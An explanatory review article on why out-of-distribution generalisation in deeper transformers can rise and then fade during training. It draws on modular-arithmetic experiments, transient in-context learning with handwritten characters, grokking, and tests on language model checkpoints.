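# Why out-of-distribution generalisation in deeper transformers can be transient and require early stopping

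## What does it mean for generalisation to new tasks to appear and then fade?

Generalisation is transient when a neural network learns to solve tasks that its training set never contained, then loses that ability later in the same training run, even though its error on the training set keeps falling. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on modular arithmetic and found this pattern. Some of the deeper transformers kept the ability only if training stopped early.

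Most of the evidence comes from small models and synthetic data, which limits how widely the findings apply. But synthetic data makes the pattern measurable, because a researcher who generates every task knows for certain which ones the model wasn't trained on, which isn't possible for a language model trained on the web.

### Transformers, training loss and checkpoints

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in the arithmetic below, whole numbers) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The sequence passes through a stack of blocks, and the number of blocks is the transformer's depth. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward layer, or MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately. Each block works on what earlier blocks have produced, so a calculation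 with several successive steps may need several blocks. He et al. compared transformers with two, four and six blocks.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the training data. For next-token prediction, the loss on one answer is usually −ln q, where q is the probability that the network gave to the correct token. This loss is ln 29, about 3.4, if the network spreads its probability evenly over 29 possible answers, and 0 if it gives the correct token a probability of 1.

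A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Testing successive checkpoints on the same kind of question shows how ability changes over training, and generalisation is transient if that ability rises and then falls. He et al. trained their models for 200,000 steps and measured accuracy on new tasks every 1,000 steps.

### A prompt of modular sums

Arithmetic modulo 29 keeps only the remainder after division by 29, so the numbers run from 0 to 28, and 36 becomes 7. In He and colleagues' experiment a task is a rule z = ax + by mod 29 with fixed coefficients a and b. There are 29 × 29 = 841 possible pairs (a, b), hence 841 tasks, and each task has 841 possible inputs (x, y). A prompt consists of worked examples of a single task, each written as x, y, z. The coefficients never appear. Here are two examples and a question:

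3, 5, 7; 4, 1, 14; 9, 2, ?

The examples amount to two equations modulo 29:

3a + 5b = 7

4a + b = 14

The second equation gives b = 14 − 4a. Substituting that into the first gives 3a + 70 − 20a = 7, or 17a = 63. Modulo 29, 63 is 5, so 17a = 5. Because 29 is prime, every number except 0 has an inverse. The inverse of 17 is 12, since 17 × 12 = 204, which is one more than 7 × 29. So a is 5 × 12 = 60, which reduces to 2, and b = 14 − 8 = 6. The task is z = 2x + 6y, and the missing number is 18 + 12 = 30, which reduces to 1.

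Two examples suffice only if they are independent. If the second had been 6, 10, 14, which is the first doubled, 29 different pairs (a, b) would still have fitted. In the experiment, a prompt holds up to 32 examples, and the loss counts the model's prediction of z in every one, including the first, where the model has no earlier examples to use.

In-context learning (ICL) is working out a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. In-weights learning (IWL) is answering from input-output associations that training has stored in the weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built a test to distinguish the two, using a model that labelled images of handwritten characters. In training, each character always had the same label and the prompt always contained labelled examples of that character,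 so the model could answer correctly either by copying from the prompt or by recalling from the weights. At test time they reassigned the labels at random within each prompt, so that recall failed but copying still worked. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is less clear in practice, because ICL can use stored information and an answer that looks like recall may come from crude copying.

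### How new is a new task?

Suppose the training set included the task (2, 6) but never the input (9, 2). A correct answer to the question above is then in-distribution generalisation, because the task is familiar and only the input is new. If the researchers had instead left (2, 6) out of training, it would be a held-out task, and He and colleagues would call a correct answer out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation.

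This is a mild form of "out of distribution". The held-out rule has the same form, modulus and prompt layout as the training rules. If 256 of the 841 tasks are in training, each value of a occurs in almost nine of them on average, so training very probably included both a = 2 and b = 6, only in other pairings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses the term similarly. It draws a finite set of training tasks from a distribution and then tests on fresh draws from the same distribution.

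Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, set a harder test. They class He and colleagues' held-out tasks as new tasks from the same distribution, and reserve "out of distribution" for tasks from a region that training never covered. Their tasks are linear functions y = w·x, where w is a ten-dimensional vector of length one, so each task is a point on a sphere. Training tasks came only from a cap around one pole. The researchers trained twelve transformers, one for each cap width from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere) in steps of 15°, and tested each model on tasks from narrow bands all the way to the opposite pole.

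With caps narrower than about 120°, the models did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With wider caps, the error was low everywhere, even near the far pole, where the correct function is almost the training function with its sign reversed. Adding noise to the examples raised the threshold to about 135°, but it stayed the same whether the models had two, three or ten blocks.

How impressive this is depends on how much of the sphere the cap leaves out. A 120° cap covers three quarters of a sphere in three dimensions and about 94 per cent of one in ten dimensions, so the missing region is small at the threshold. But the threshold stayed near 120° when Goddard and colleagues reduced the dimension to three, which suggests that high-dimensional geometry isn't the whole explanation. There was also some transfer below the threshold. Near the far pole, models trained on caps of 45° or more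 did better than an ideal Bayesian estimator that takes the cap as its prior and so can never guess outside it.

"Task diversity" usually means the number of different tasks in the training set, but it can also mean the width of the cap. The same experiments separate the two. Goddard and colleagues varied both across 480 models and found three outcomes. Some models failed on new tasks even inside the cap, some handled new tasks inside the cap but not outside it, and the rest handled both. A model in the second group would pass the kind of test He and colleagues used but fail on tasks outside the cap. Other kinds of novelty may be harder still. Goddard and colleagues cite studies in which transformers largely failed when the inputs came from a new distribution or when the relation between prompt and answer changed.

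All these measurements come from the end of training, after the models had converged, so they don't show whether any model generalised better earlier.

### Memorising and generalising solutions

A network can reach low training loss on a family of tasks in two ways. With a memorising solution, it identifies which training task the prompt comes from and applies that task. With a generalising solution, it infers the task from the prompt, even if the task was not in training.

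Wurgaft and colleagues illustrate the difference with a version of the urn problem. Each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls, and the model must predict the next draw from the previous ones. The memorising solution compares the draws with the urns from training and predicts from those that match best. The generalising solution predicts from how often each colour has been drawn. If the urn was not in training, these counts still converge on its true mix, but the memorising solution can only predict a blend of the training urns.

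In the arithmetic example, the memorising solution searches its stored pairs (a, b) for one that fits both examples. If (2, 6) is stored, the solution succeeds for any x and y, including inputs that were not in the training data. If (2, 6) was held out, no stored pair fits both examples, so the solution has no correct pair to apply.

So "memorising" here means storing tasks rather than individual answers. The contrast between the two solutions is therefore not quite the contrast between IWL and ICL, because the memorising solution also reads the prompt, as He and colleagues stress. Without the examples, it could not select the right stored task. In Singh and colleagues' character task the two contrasts are much closer, because the stored associations are the labels themselves.

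Storing tasks can lower the training loss. After one worked example, 29 of the 841 rules still fit. If the model has stored 256 training tasks, only nine or ten of those will fit on average, so its next guess is more likely to be right. A shift from the generalising to the memorising solution can therefore ruin performance on held-out tasks even as the training loss falls.

### Early stopping

Early stopping means ending training, or keeping an earlier checkpoint, before the training loss has stopped falling. *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (Prechelt, 1998) describes the basic method, which is to set aside part of the training data as a validation set, train on the rest, check the validation error every few epochs (passes through the training data), and stop when it rises. The final model uses the weights that had the lowest validation error.

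Early stopping takes some judgement even in its original setting, because real error curves are bumpy. In one of Prechelt's runs, with a small network, the validation error passed through 16 local minima, the lowest at epoch 205, before serious overfitting began at about epoch 400. He compared 14 stopping rules on 12 problems and found that rules that stopped later lowered the test error by about 4 per cent but took roughly four times as much training time. All of these rules rely on validation error resembling error in use.

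### Overfitting, grokking and forgetting

In ordinary overfitting, the training error falls while the error on unseen examples of the same problem rises. An overfitting model would keep answering its training inputs for the task (2, 6) correctly but begin to fail on the unseen input (9, 2). Under transience, the model can keep answering (9, 2) correctly, or do so more often, because a stored task works for every input. It gets worse on rules that training left out, such as 5x + 11y. Perfect training accuracy does not distinguish overfitting from transience, because deep networks can typically fit every example in a training set of millions (*Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*).

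Grokking is the opposite pattern, in which generalisation appears long after the model has fit its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a two-block transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. The validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling again, so stopping at the first rise would have prevented the model from generalising. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) cautions that grokking on other kinds of data has required much larger initial weights than usual.

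Singh and colleagues describe the fading of ICL as "in a sense" the opposite of grokking, since the model moves from a more general solution to a less general one. The tests also differ, because Power and colleagues, in their grokking experiments, tested in-distribution generalisation to the missing entries of a single table and used no held-out task.

In-distribution generalisation can also collapse late in training. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits and a transformer on modular addition, continuing well after each had grokked. Test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect, which they call anti-grokking. They describe both collapses as a return to chance, but they also report that the digit classifier's accuracy fell to 0.5, and guessing among ten digits would give 0.1. Both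 networks got worse on unseen inputs from the task they were trained on. Anti-grokking is therefore related to transience, and it is a reason to check in-distribution accuracy before attributing a drop in accuracy on new tasks to their novelty.

Catastrophic forgetting normally means that a network learns one task, then trains only on another, and the new learning overwrites the old. In a transient run, the training set stays the same and never includes the held-out tasks. Usage varies, however. Prakash and Martin apply "catastrophic forgetting" to a collapse on unchanged data, and Wurgaft and colleagues refer to transience as the "forgetting" of OOD ability, in quotation marks.

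## What did the modular arithmetic experiment find?

In He and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on held-out rules rose and then fell during training most clearly in six-block transformers trained on 256 of the 841 possible rules. Six-block models trained on 512 rules could still solve held-out rules at the end of training. So the outcome depended on the number of training tasks as well as on depth.

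### Models and training settings

Every model had four attention heads per block and a width of 512, so it represented each token as a list of 512 numbers. A full prompt had 32 examples of three tokens each, or 96 tokens.

He and colleagues used AdamW, a standard training algorithm that adapts the size of each weight's updates and also pulls the weights towards zero. They set the strength of that pull, called weight decay, to 2.0. Training ran for 200,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences per step. The learning rate, which scales every update, rose to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 5 per cent of training and then followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of that value. They chose the learning rate and weight decay by trying several values on two-block models, then used the same values for deeper models. They report that these settings worked well there too, but they did not repeat the search at each depth.

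The researchers divided the inputs as well as the rules. A fraction α of the 841 input pairs (x, y) went into training, so α = 0.6 means about 505 pairs, and the remaining pairs served as new inputs. Crossing the two divisions gives four sets of prompts:

- training tasks with training inputs, the only set on which the models trained
- training tasks with new inputs, which test in-distribution generalisation
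- held-out tasks with training inputs
- held-out tasks with new inputs, where the model has met neither the rule nor any input pair in the prompt

### Why the training data needed careful arrangement

In early trials, models that had to learn several rules at once made no progress. He et al. suspected that the rules were interfering with one another, so they changed the choice of rules and the make-up of each batch (the group of sequences used for a single update).

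The researchers chose the training rules in sets of four, at the corners of a rectangle in the 29 × 29 table of coefficients, such as (2, 6), (2, 11), (5, 6) and (5, 11). Each rule shares a coefficient with two others in its set. The researchers reasoned that a model that had already learned (2, 6) would find (2, 11) easier to learn, since only one coefficient would be unfamiliar.

Each batch also held the same number of sequences from every training rule, and all the rules shared the same inputs in the same order. With 256 rules, a batch of 1,024 sequences contained four lists of inputs, each used once with every rule. Two sequences with the same inputs therefore differed only in their values of z, and only the rule could explain the difference.

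He and colleagues could not get the models to train without these batches. When they used neither the rectangles nor the balanced batches, the loss typically stuck at about 3.0. At that loss, the models assigned the correct answer a probability of about one in 20, barely better than random guessing among 29 options.

Even with the full arrangement, a four-block model with 256 training tasks and α = 0.8 learned six of its rules almost instantly and the others only later. Ordinary training data isn't balanced the way this arrangement is, which is one reason to be careful about applying the results to language models.

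### Four phases and a threshold of about 256 tasks

He and colleagues varied the number of tasks and the fraction of inputs used in training, and sorted the six-block models into four phases. A model counted as solving a set of prompts if its accuracy on them reached 75 per cent. Models in all four phases could solve the training set.

| Phase | Training tasks, new inputs | Held-out tasks, training inputs | Held-out tasks, new inputs |
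|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorisation | No | No | No |
| In-distribution generalisation | Yes | No | No |
| Out-of-distribution memorisation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In these names, "memorisation" means that the model fails on new inputs. The previous section's memorising solution stores whole tasks and applies them to any input, so a model with that solution belongs under in-distribution generalisation.

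More training inputs improved accuracy on new inputs to familiar tasks, much as more data helps a model to grok a single table. Success on held-out tasks depended mainly on the number of training tasks, and models began to solve them when trained on about 256 tasks, or 30 per cent of all the rules. Models trained on more tasks also needed fewer examples in the prompt. He and colleagues suggest that a model can store a short list of training tasks but not a long one, so when the list is long it has to work out the rule from the prompt.

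When models could solve held-out tasks, they were less accurate on the training set, and in two-block models this accuracy fell drastically. This fits the idea that the models no longer used a stored list, which would have helped them with short prompts.

When He et al. repeated the six-block experiment with the larger moduli 37 and 47, which allow 1,369 and 2,209 rules, the models needed more training tasks before they could solve new ones. These comparisons used each model's best performance, so they don't show whether the ability lasted.

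The same caution applies to the threshold of 256 tasks. The phase diagram uses early stopping and takes the best of three random seeds (runs that differ only in their random starting weights and sampling), although He and colleagues' introduction describes the phases as the state of the models at the end of training. The threshold is therefore the number of tasks at which at least one run generalised at some point. For six-block models with 256 tasks and α = 0.6, the ability had faded by the last step, so lasting generalisation required more tasks.

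It is also unclear whether every depth goes through all four phases. In the main text, He and colleagues write that the two-block model has so little capacity that it skips in-distribution generalisation and goes straight from memorisation to solving held-out tasks. But in an appendix they write that the four-phase account holds at the other depths too.

### The rise and fall at depth six

The key curve shows accuracy on held-out tasks with new inputs, averaged over three seeds, for six-block models with 256 training tasks and α = 0.6. Accuracy rises to a peak, then drops before training ends at 200,000 steps. He and colleagues plot this curve but do not state the peak accuracy, the step at which it occurs or the final accuracy in their text.

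With 512 tasks, the general method prevailed, and the model could still generalise out of distribution at the end of training. Generalisation was therefore transient in a middle range, where there were enough tasks for the model to find a general solution but too few for it to keep that solution. He and colleagues write more broadly in their abstract that OOD generalisation in deeper models is transient and that early stopping is necessary, but their results with 512 tasks show that a deep model can keep this ability without early stopping.

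The accuracy curve is noisy because each measurement used only 16 randomly sampled sequences, even though a training set of 256 rules leaves 585 held out. If accuracy counts only the last answer in each sequence, one answer changes a single run's accuracy by about 6 percentage points. When the true accuracy is 50 per cent, the standard error of the average over three runs is about 7 points. Noise of that size could easily shift the apparent peak, but it is much less likely to produce a decline that continues over many checkpoints, particularly as the researchers took a fresh measurement every 1,000 steps.

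If the three seeds' runs peaked at different times, averaging them would produce a curve with a lower and broader peak than any single run. It is also hard to estimate from three seeds how often such a run loses the ability, or how widely the timing varies.

### The loss after one example

The models predict z in every example, so a single prompt shows how the loss changes as examples accumulate. He and colleagues measured this change at the end of training with α = 0.6, using 128 sequences from held-out tasks with new inputs.

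When there were few training tasks, the loss rose as the prompt gave more examples, as one would expect if the model matched a new rule to the wrong stored rule and grew more confident about it. With 512 training tasks, the loss did not rise after the first example at any of the three depths, and in the six-block model it fell steadily.

With 256 tasks, the results differed by depth. The six-block model had the strongest surge in loss after one example and was heavily biased towards memorised tasks. The four-block model's loss also surged, but then dropped notably as more examples arrived, so it could still learn a new rule from the prompt. The two-block model had a milder surge but failed to learn held-out rules from the prompt at all. He et al. attribute the surge to memorised tasks, a mechanism explained in a later section.

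He and colleagues take the combination of a surge and a later drop as a sign that the network contains two circuits, one for stored tasks and one for the general method. In their account, the memorising circuit in the six-block model with 256 tasks is suppressed at first but eventually dominates. They describe competition between the circuits as the "likely" cause of the rise and fall. The loss curves are compatible with this explanation, but they come from the final checkpoint, so they show a mixture of behaviours at one moment and cannot show one circuit gaining on the other over time. He and colleagues did not track the strength of either circuit during training.

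### Ratio Matching

To find out how the models solve held-out tasks, He and colleagues tested two-block and four-block models on the held-out rule (6, 6). They kept the examples in the prompt fixed, tried all 841 possible questions and recorded which the models answered correctly. The pattern of correct answers suggested two algorithms.

Ratio Matching relies on a single earlier example. If the new input is a multiple of an earlier input, the answer is the same multiple of the earlier answer. Take the example from the previous section in which the hidden rule gave

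3, 5, 7

and suppose that the question is 21, 6. Multiplying (3, 5) by 7 gives (21, 35), and 35 reduces to 6 modulo 29, so the question is 7 times the example. The answer is 7 × 7 = 49, which reduces to 20. The rule itself, z = 2x + 6y, gives 42 + 36 = 78, which also reduces to 20. At no point does the method need the coefficients 2 and 6.

The name reflects that multiples of one input share the same ratio y/x modulo 29. A single example covers only 29 of the 841 possible questions, including (0, 0), whose answer is always 0. If every rule is allowed, all 29 answers to any other question remain equally possible, so no general method could do better at that stage. After one example, both the two-block and four-block models answered the multiples correctly and missed the rest.

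Ratio Matching's coverage grows slowly as the prompt gets longer. Apart from (0, 0), the inputs fall into 30 groups, one for each possible ratio (including the case x = 0). If inputs are random, the chance that at least one of k examples shares a group with the question is about 1 − (29/30)ᵏ, which is 29 per cent for 10 examples and 65 per cent for 31, the most that can precede a question in a 32-example prompt. A model that could only do Ratio Matching would therefore stay well short of perfect accuracy however long it trained.

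### Modular Regression

Modular Regression searches for multipliers that make several earlier inputs add up to the new input, then applies the same multipliers to the earlier answers.

The previous section's problem shows the difference. The examples were (3, 5) with answer 7 and (4, 1) with answer 14, and the question was (9, 2). This question is not a multiple of either example, so Ratio Matching has nothing to offer. But 17 times the first input plus 4 times the second gives

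17 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 67, which reduces to 9

17 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 89, which reduces to 2

Combining the answers in the same way gives 17 × 7 + 4 × 14 = 175, which reduces to 1. Solving for a and b in the previous section gave the same answer.

Two examples are enough to answer any question if they have different ratios, as 29 out of 30 random pairs do. The four-block model still showed only Ratio Matching with two examples, but with about ten it combined examples and came close to perfect accuracy. Ratio Matching alone would have covered fewer than a third of the questions at that point, which is strong evidence for a second algorithm.

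The two-block model mostly stayed with Ratio Matching even in long prompts. He and colleagues attributed this to its limited capacity, since it had learned to multiply but could barely add the results. The limit was probably not absolute, because two-block models that reached the 75 per cent criterion for a phase would have needed some way of combining examples. Matching and guessing together give about 66 per cent accuracy on the last question of a full prompt.

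The change from Ratio Matching to Modular Regression happens within a single prompt, while the weights stay fixed. This is separate from the loss of ability during training, when the weights do change.

### What the network does inside

Both algorithms need multiplication modulo 29, and the networks appear to simplify it with logarithms. Every number from 1 to 28 is a power of 27 modulo 29, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents and subtracting 28 if the sum is 28 or more. For example, the exponent of 2 is 15 and the exponent of 3 is 19. These add up to 34, which becomes 6 after subtracting 28, and 27⁶ modulo 29 is 6, the product of 2 and 3. Because the exponents wrap round at 28, they can be represented naturally as points on a circle.

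He and colleagues found such circles. In the two-block model, one attention head in the first block attends only to the current token and the two before it, which keeps it roughly within one example. When the researchers projected this head's output onto the two directions in which it varied most, the input pairs formed 28-point circles arranged around a larger circle, ordered by the exponents of x and y. A head in the second block connects each example with earlier ones, as Ratio Matching requires. The four-block model had a head with a similar circular pattern, followed by an MLP that appears to carry out division. At a later stage, the model's internal output was nearly the same for all inputs with the same ratio y/x.

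The last block of the four-block model also showed the change of algorithm. After two examples, its output separated inputs whose ratio matched one of the examples from the rest, which it treated alike. In longer prompts, it grouped inputs by their value of ax + by, as expected if the model had inferred the rule.

In models that had trained on fewer tasks and could not solve held-out ones, the attention patterns were broken up and the circles lost their shape. This link between structure and ability is a correlation, though. He and colleagues could not find a clear trace of how the MLPs perform addition, the skill that separates the two algorithms, and they say they do not understand the role of every component in the deeper networks.

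A test with wrong answers in the prompt gave some further support. In long prompts, the four-block model was unaffected by one corrupted example and held up well when about 40 per cent of the answers were wrong. Wrong answers easily overwhelmed the two-block model. A method that draws on many examples at once can tolerate errors better than one that copies from a single matching example, which has to be right.

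These findings explain how models generalise more than how they stop generalising. The researchers mapped the predictions of two-block and four-block models trained on 512 tasks, where the ability lasted. They did not analyse six-block models trained on 256 tasks in the same way, before and after the peak, so it is unclear whether those models lose Modular Regression itself or keep it in some form while stored tasks come to dominate the output.

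### Is the ability also transient at depth four?

In the caption to their main results for two and four blocks, He and colleagues write that the transience does not appear. In an appendix with further training curves, however, they write that "even for d=4, ICL can be a transient", and that the transience goes away with more tasks or more inputs.

The appendix gives better evidence of a fall in accuracy, because it tracks accuracy through training and averages three seeds. The figure in the main text shows early-stopped accuracy and loss at the final checkpoint. Neither alone can show a fall, since a model that still has some ability at the end may have peaked higher earlier. That would fit the four-block model with 256 tasks, whose loss on held-out rules still dropped as the prompt grew.

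If the appendix is right, the pattern is not limited to six-block models, and the factors that remove it at depth four (more tasks and more inputs) are properties of the data. The two-block results are harder to interpret. With 256 tasks and α = 0.6, the two-block model could not learn held-out rules from the prompt at the end of training, but this is not a loss if the model never had the ability. A later section examines whether depth itself is responsible.

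### A partial repeat in 2026

In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) reused the six-block design to study how a model's uncertainty changes when it groks. They kept the modulus, the width, the 32-example prompts and the rectangular choice of rules, and trained models with four random seeds for each combination of number of tasks and input fraction. They trained one set of models with AdamW, using a weight decay of 1 (half of He and colleagues' value), and another with IVON, a training method that learns a range of plausible values for each weight.

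The threshold reappeared, at least on inputs seen in training. With 256 or 512 training tasks, both sets of models solved held-out tasks on these inputs with high accuracy, regardless of the fraction of inputs included in training. On new inputs, the models solved held-out tasks only at the highest task numbers. Their accuracy there also depended on that fraction, and IVON did well only when it was high.

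Qchohi and Rossi report no decline over training, but their experiment could easily have missed one. Their models with 256 tasks trained for 100,000 steps, half as long as He and colleagues' models, and only those with 512 tasks trained for 200,000. The AdamW results also come from the final model, so a weak score on new inputs could mean that the model had lost the ability or had never gained it. Only accuracy curves for the individual runs could distinguish these cases. The strong scores on familiar inputs don't contradict He and colleagues' finding, because the rise and fall in accuracy they reported was on new inputs.

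## Where else has the rise and fall been seen?

In 2023, a year before the modular arithmetic results, Singh and colleagues were the first to describe systematically an ability that rises and then fades during training. Their transformers learned to read the labels of handwritten characters from the prompt, then slowly stopped. Researchers later found similar declines in other small models and in language models during fine-tuning. There is less evidence from pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and it is harder to interpret.

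### Handwritten characters with reassigned labels

The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 images of each. Singh and colleagues used 1,600 of these characters in their main experiment and gave each one a fixed label. A training prompt had eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled one. Three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled image, three showed a second character, and the other two each showed another character. Because two characters appeared equally often, the model could not succeed by picking the most frequent label.

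To test in-context learning, the researchers gave the model prompts with four images of each of two characters, and randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the characters. They compared only the model's probabilities for 0 and 1, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. A separate test of recall used the labels from training, but the final character did not appear among the examples, so guessing would be right once in 1,600 attempts.

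The standard model had 12 blocks and a width of 64. Accuracy on the reassigned labels rose to a peak and then declined slowly, while the training loss kept falling and recall slowly improved. Two runs with different random seeds behaved alike.

The decline was easy to miss because it came late in training. Chan and colleagues used the same design in 2022 but stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, whereas Singh and colleagues continued most runs for 50 million. Chan and colleagues did see in-context learning fade when some training prompts lacked a labelled example of the character being tested, but those prompts force a model to store labels, so the fading was less surprising. In Singh and colleagues' main experiment, the model could always solve the training task by copying a label from the prompt, but it still switched to recalling stored labels.

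The same prompt almost never appeared twice in training, because the images can be combined in about 10²⁷ ways. But with 32 prompts per step and nine images per prompt, each of the 32,000 images appeared about 450,000 times on average in 50 million steps. Common words also appear very often in a language model's training data, but a particular fact or passage may appear only a few times. The number of steps at which copying faded here is therefore weak evidence of when a language model might reach the same point.

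The choice of test also affects when a decline becomes visible. In some shorter runs, Singh and colleagues swapped the usual labels of the two characters in the prompt, so that a model would answer correctly if it copied the label from the prompt and wrongly if it recalled the label from training. With 12,800 characters, including rotated and flipped versions of the originals, accuracy on the standard test did not decline during the run, but accuracy on the swapped labels had already peaked and fallen. With 1,600 characters, accuracy on the swapped labels rose briefly and then fell, never reaching 50 per cent.

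### The same task with a language model's tokens

To make the data more like language, Singh and colleagues replaced the images with token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a language model's input tokens. They took these from the four sizes of Meta's first LLaMA model, grouped similar tokens and treated each group as a character. One group contained "Britain", "England", "Madrid", "Spanish" and "Espagne". They made two datasets from each model size, and every dataset had 3,200 groups of five tokens.

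In-context learning appeared and then faded on all eight datasets, with a lower peak and an earlier decline than in the image experiments. It was also more fragile, and did not appear at all with one set of starting weights. These results show that the decline does not depend on images, but not that it happens in text, because the researchers trained a new transformer on lists of labelled tokens rather than sentences.

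### How reassigned labels differ from held-out rules

In a prompt with reassigned labels, the characters and labels are familiar and only their pairing is new. The model only has to copy a label, whereas a held-out rule in He and colleagues' arithmetic requires it to calculate a number that may not appear in the prompt.

The benefit of storage also differs between the two training tasks. Stored arithmetic rules help early in the prompt, before the examples have determined the rule. In the character task, the prompt always determines the answer, so any advantage of recall must have another source; a later section discusses the possibilities.

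Finally, a reassigned label competes with the label the model has stored for that character. Accuracy could therefore fall because the model increasingly recalls the stored label, even if it could still copy the new one from the context. The model has no stored answer for a held-out arithmetic rule, although similar stored rules can still interfere.

### A one-block model with truly new tasks

A later experiment resembled He and colleagues' test more closely. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, studied how transformers learn to classify points from examples in the prompt. In their version of the task, the points lie on a sphere, and each point's class is determined by which of five "class vectors" is nearest. The model sees 30 labelled points, six from each class, but not the class vectors, and has to classify one more point.

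Each set of five class vectors is a task. In most of the paper, every prompt had its own random set, so there were no recurring sets for the model to store. For an experiment on transience, the researchers trained models on prompts from only m fixed sets and tested them on new random sets, which were held-out tasks from the same distribution, as in the arithmetic experiment.

The model was tiny, with a single block, one attention head and a width of 8. The researchers trained it for two million steps, with 2,048 prompts per step, and varied m:

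- With 2 sets, the model was poor at new tasks throughout and seemed to store the training tasks immediately.
- With 4, 8 or 16 sets, its accuracy on new tasks rose and then faded.
- With 512 or 2,048 sets, the ability was much more persistent.

In a longer run with 16 sets, accuracy on the training tasks kept improving while accuracy on new tasks fell. When accuracy on new tasks peaked, the model's weights resembled, with some noise, those the researchers had derived for an in-context method in which nearby examples count most towards the answer. The resemblance was gone by the end of training.

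Dragutinović and colleagues describe the change as a shift to in-weights learning. However, the end state is closer to a memorising solution than to in-weights learning, because the same point can belong to different classes in different stored sets, so the model still has to read the prompt.

The arithmetic experiment also had a middle range of task counts in which the ability faded. That range included 256 tasks, compared with 4 to 16 here, so it depends heavily on the tasks and the model. A later section discusses whether depth is the cause, given the decline in a one-block model, and covers similar results from transformers that learned to predict Markov chains.

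### Does it happen when language models learn from text?

No published experiment appears to have shown directly that a large language model learns to solve held-out tasks during pretraining and then loses the ability in the same run. Such an experiment would be difficult, partly because researchers cannot easily be sure which tasks a web-scale training set leaves out. It would also need checkpoints from throughout the run, which developers of the largest commercial models usually do not publish.

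Singh and colleagues did not train large language models either, and they call this perhaps the most significant limitation of their work. They suggest that the large vocabulary and uneven word frequencies of natural language may delay the decline. They also note that developers often choose training settings using validation data that includes tasks requiring in-context learning. This could steer developers away from settings under which a model loses that ability, so released models would rarely show the decline.

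Several groups have tested published checkpoints for related abilities. Their results are mixed, and none of the tests is equivalent to evaluating a model on a held-out arithmetic rule.

#### Words the model has never seen

The closest evidence comes from tests with unfamiliar tokens. In "the gluck is wug", a reader can tell from position alone that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested in *Dual Process Learning* whether language models can do the same when random numbers replace a word's embedding. They call this ability structural in-context learning.

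They first used the MultiBERTs, a public set of models trained to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles. At each checkpoint they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input, to tell nouns from adjectives in ordinary sentences. They then tested the probe on sentences with random embeddings in place of both the noun and the adjective. Averaged over three models, accuracy on these sentences rose sharply early in pretraining and fell to chance by the end.

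Another test used real words in the wrong places, as in "the happy is dog". Early in training the probe tended to classify these words by position, and later it relied more on the words themselves.

However, the fall to chance may be partly due to the probe. The probe learns from ordinary words, so as the model stores more about each word, the probe can use that information instead of position. Random embeddings contain no such information, so the probe could fail on them even if the model still represented their positions.

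Anand and colleagues ran another test without a probe, using checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model that predicts the next token. The model had to complete a syllogism:

All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are ...

The researchers compared the model's probability for the correct answer, Z, with its probability for Y. When all three terms were ordinary letters, accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent over training. When X was a random embedding, accuracy rose early and then fell below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

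A score below chance means that the model favoured Y. Y followed X in the first premise and appears twice in the prompt, so the model may have been copying it. If so, the model was still using the context, but incorrectly.

Both tests have a further problem, because random embeddings become less like the learned ones as training continues. At the start every embedding is random. In a small model that Anand and colleagues trained on artificial sentences, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives later formed separate clusters far from the random ones, and the model lost its ability to handle random tokens at about the same time. A held-out arithmetic rule avoids this problem because it uses the same 29 numbers throughout.

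An experiment with GPT-2 large, an older language model, suggests that the ability to reason may survive. Its accuracy on the syllogism with an unseen token was only 2 per cent. Anand and colleagues then fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia sentences, replacing about a tenth of the tokens with random embeddings, and accuracy rose to 93 per cent. This quick recovery without syllogism training suggests that GPT-2 could already draw the conclusion and mainly had to learn to handle unfamiliar embeddings. These experiments are good evidence that language models' ability to handle new tokens can be transient, but weak evidence that their ability to solve new tasks is.

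#### Copying and learning from examples

Tests with ordinary tokens have mostly found no late decline. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) covers two sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, at eleven checkpoints between 21 billion and 4 trillion tokens of training. The first checkpoint probably comes after in-context learning has appeared, because earlier work on 34 transformers found that in-context learning improves sharply after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, according to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025).

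When a prompt repeated a label, that label was the model's top prediction at every checkpoint, in both sizes. But the test used only thirty prompts of each type, and copying a repeated label is easy. Singh and colleagues' results with swapped labels showed that an easy test can miss the start of a decline. On a harder version, where each label appeared only once, the smaller model failed at every checkpoint, so its results could not show a decline.

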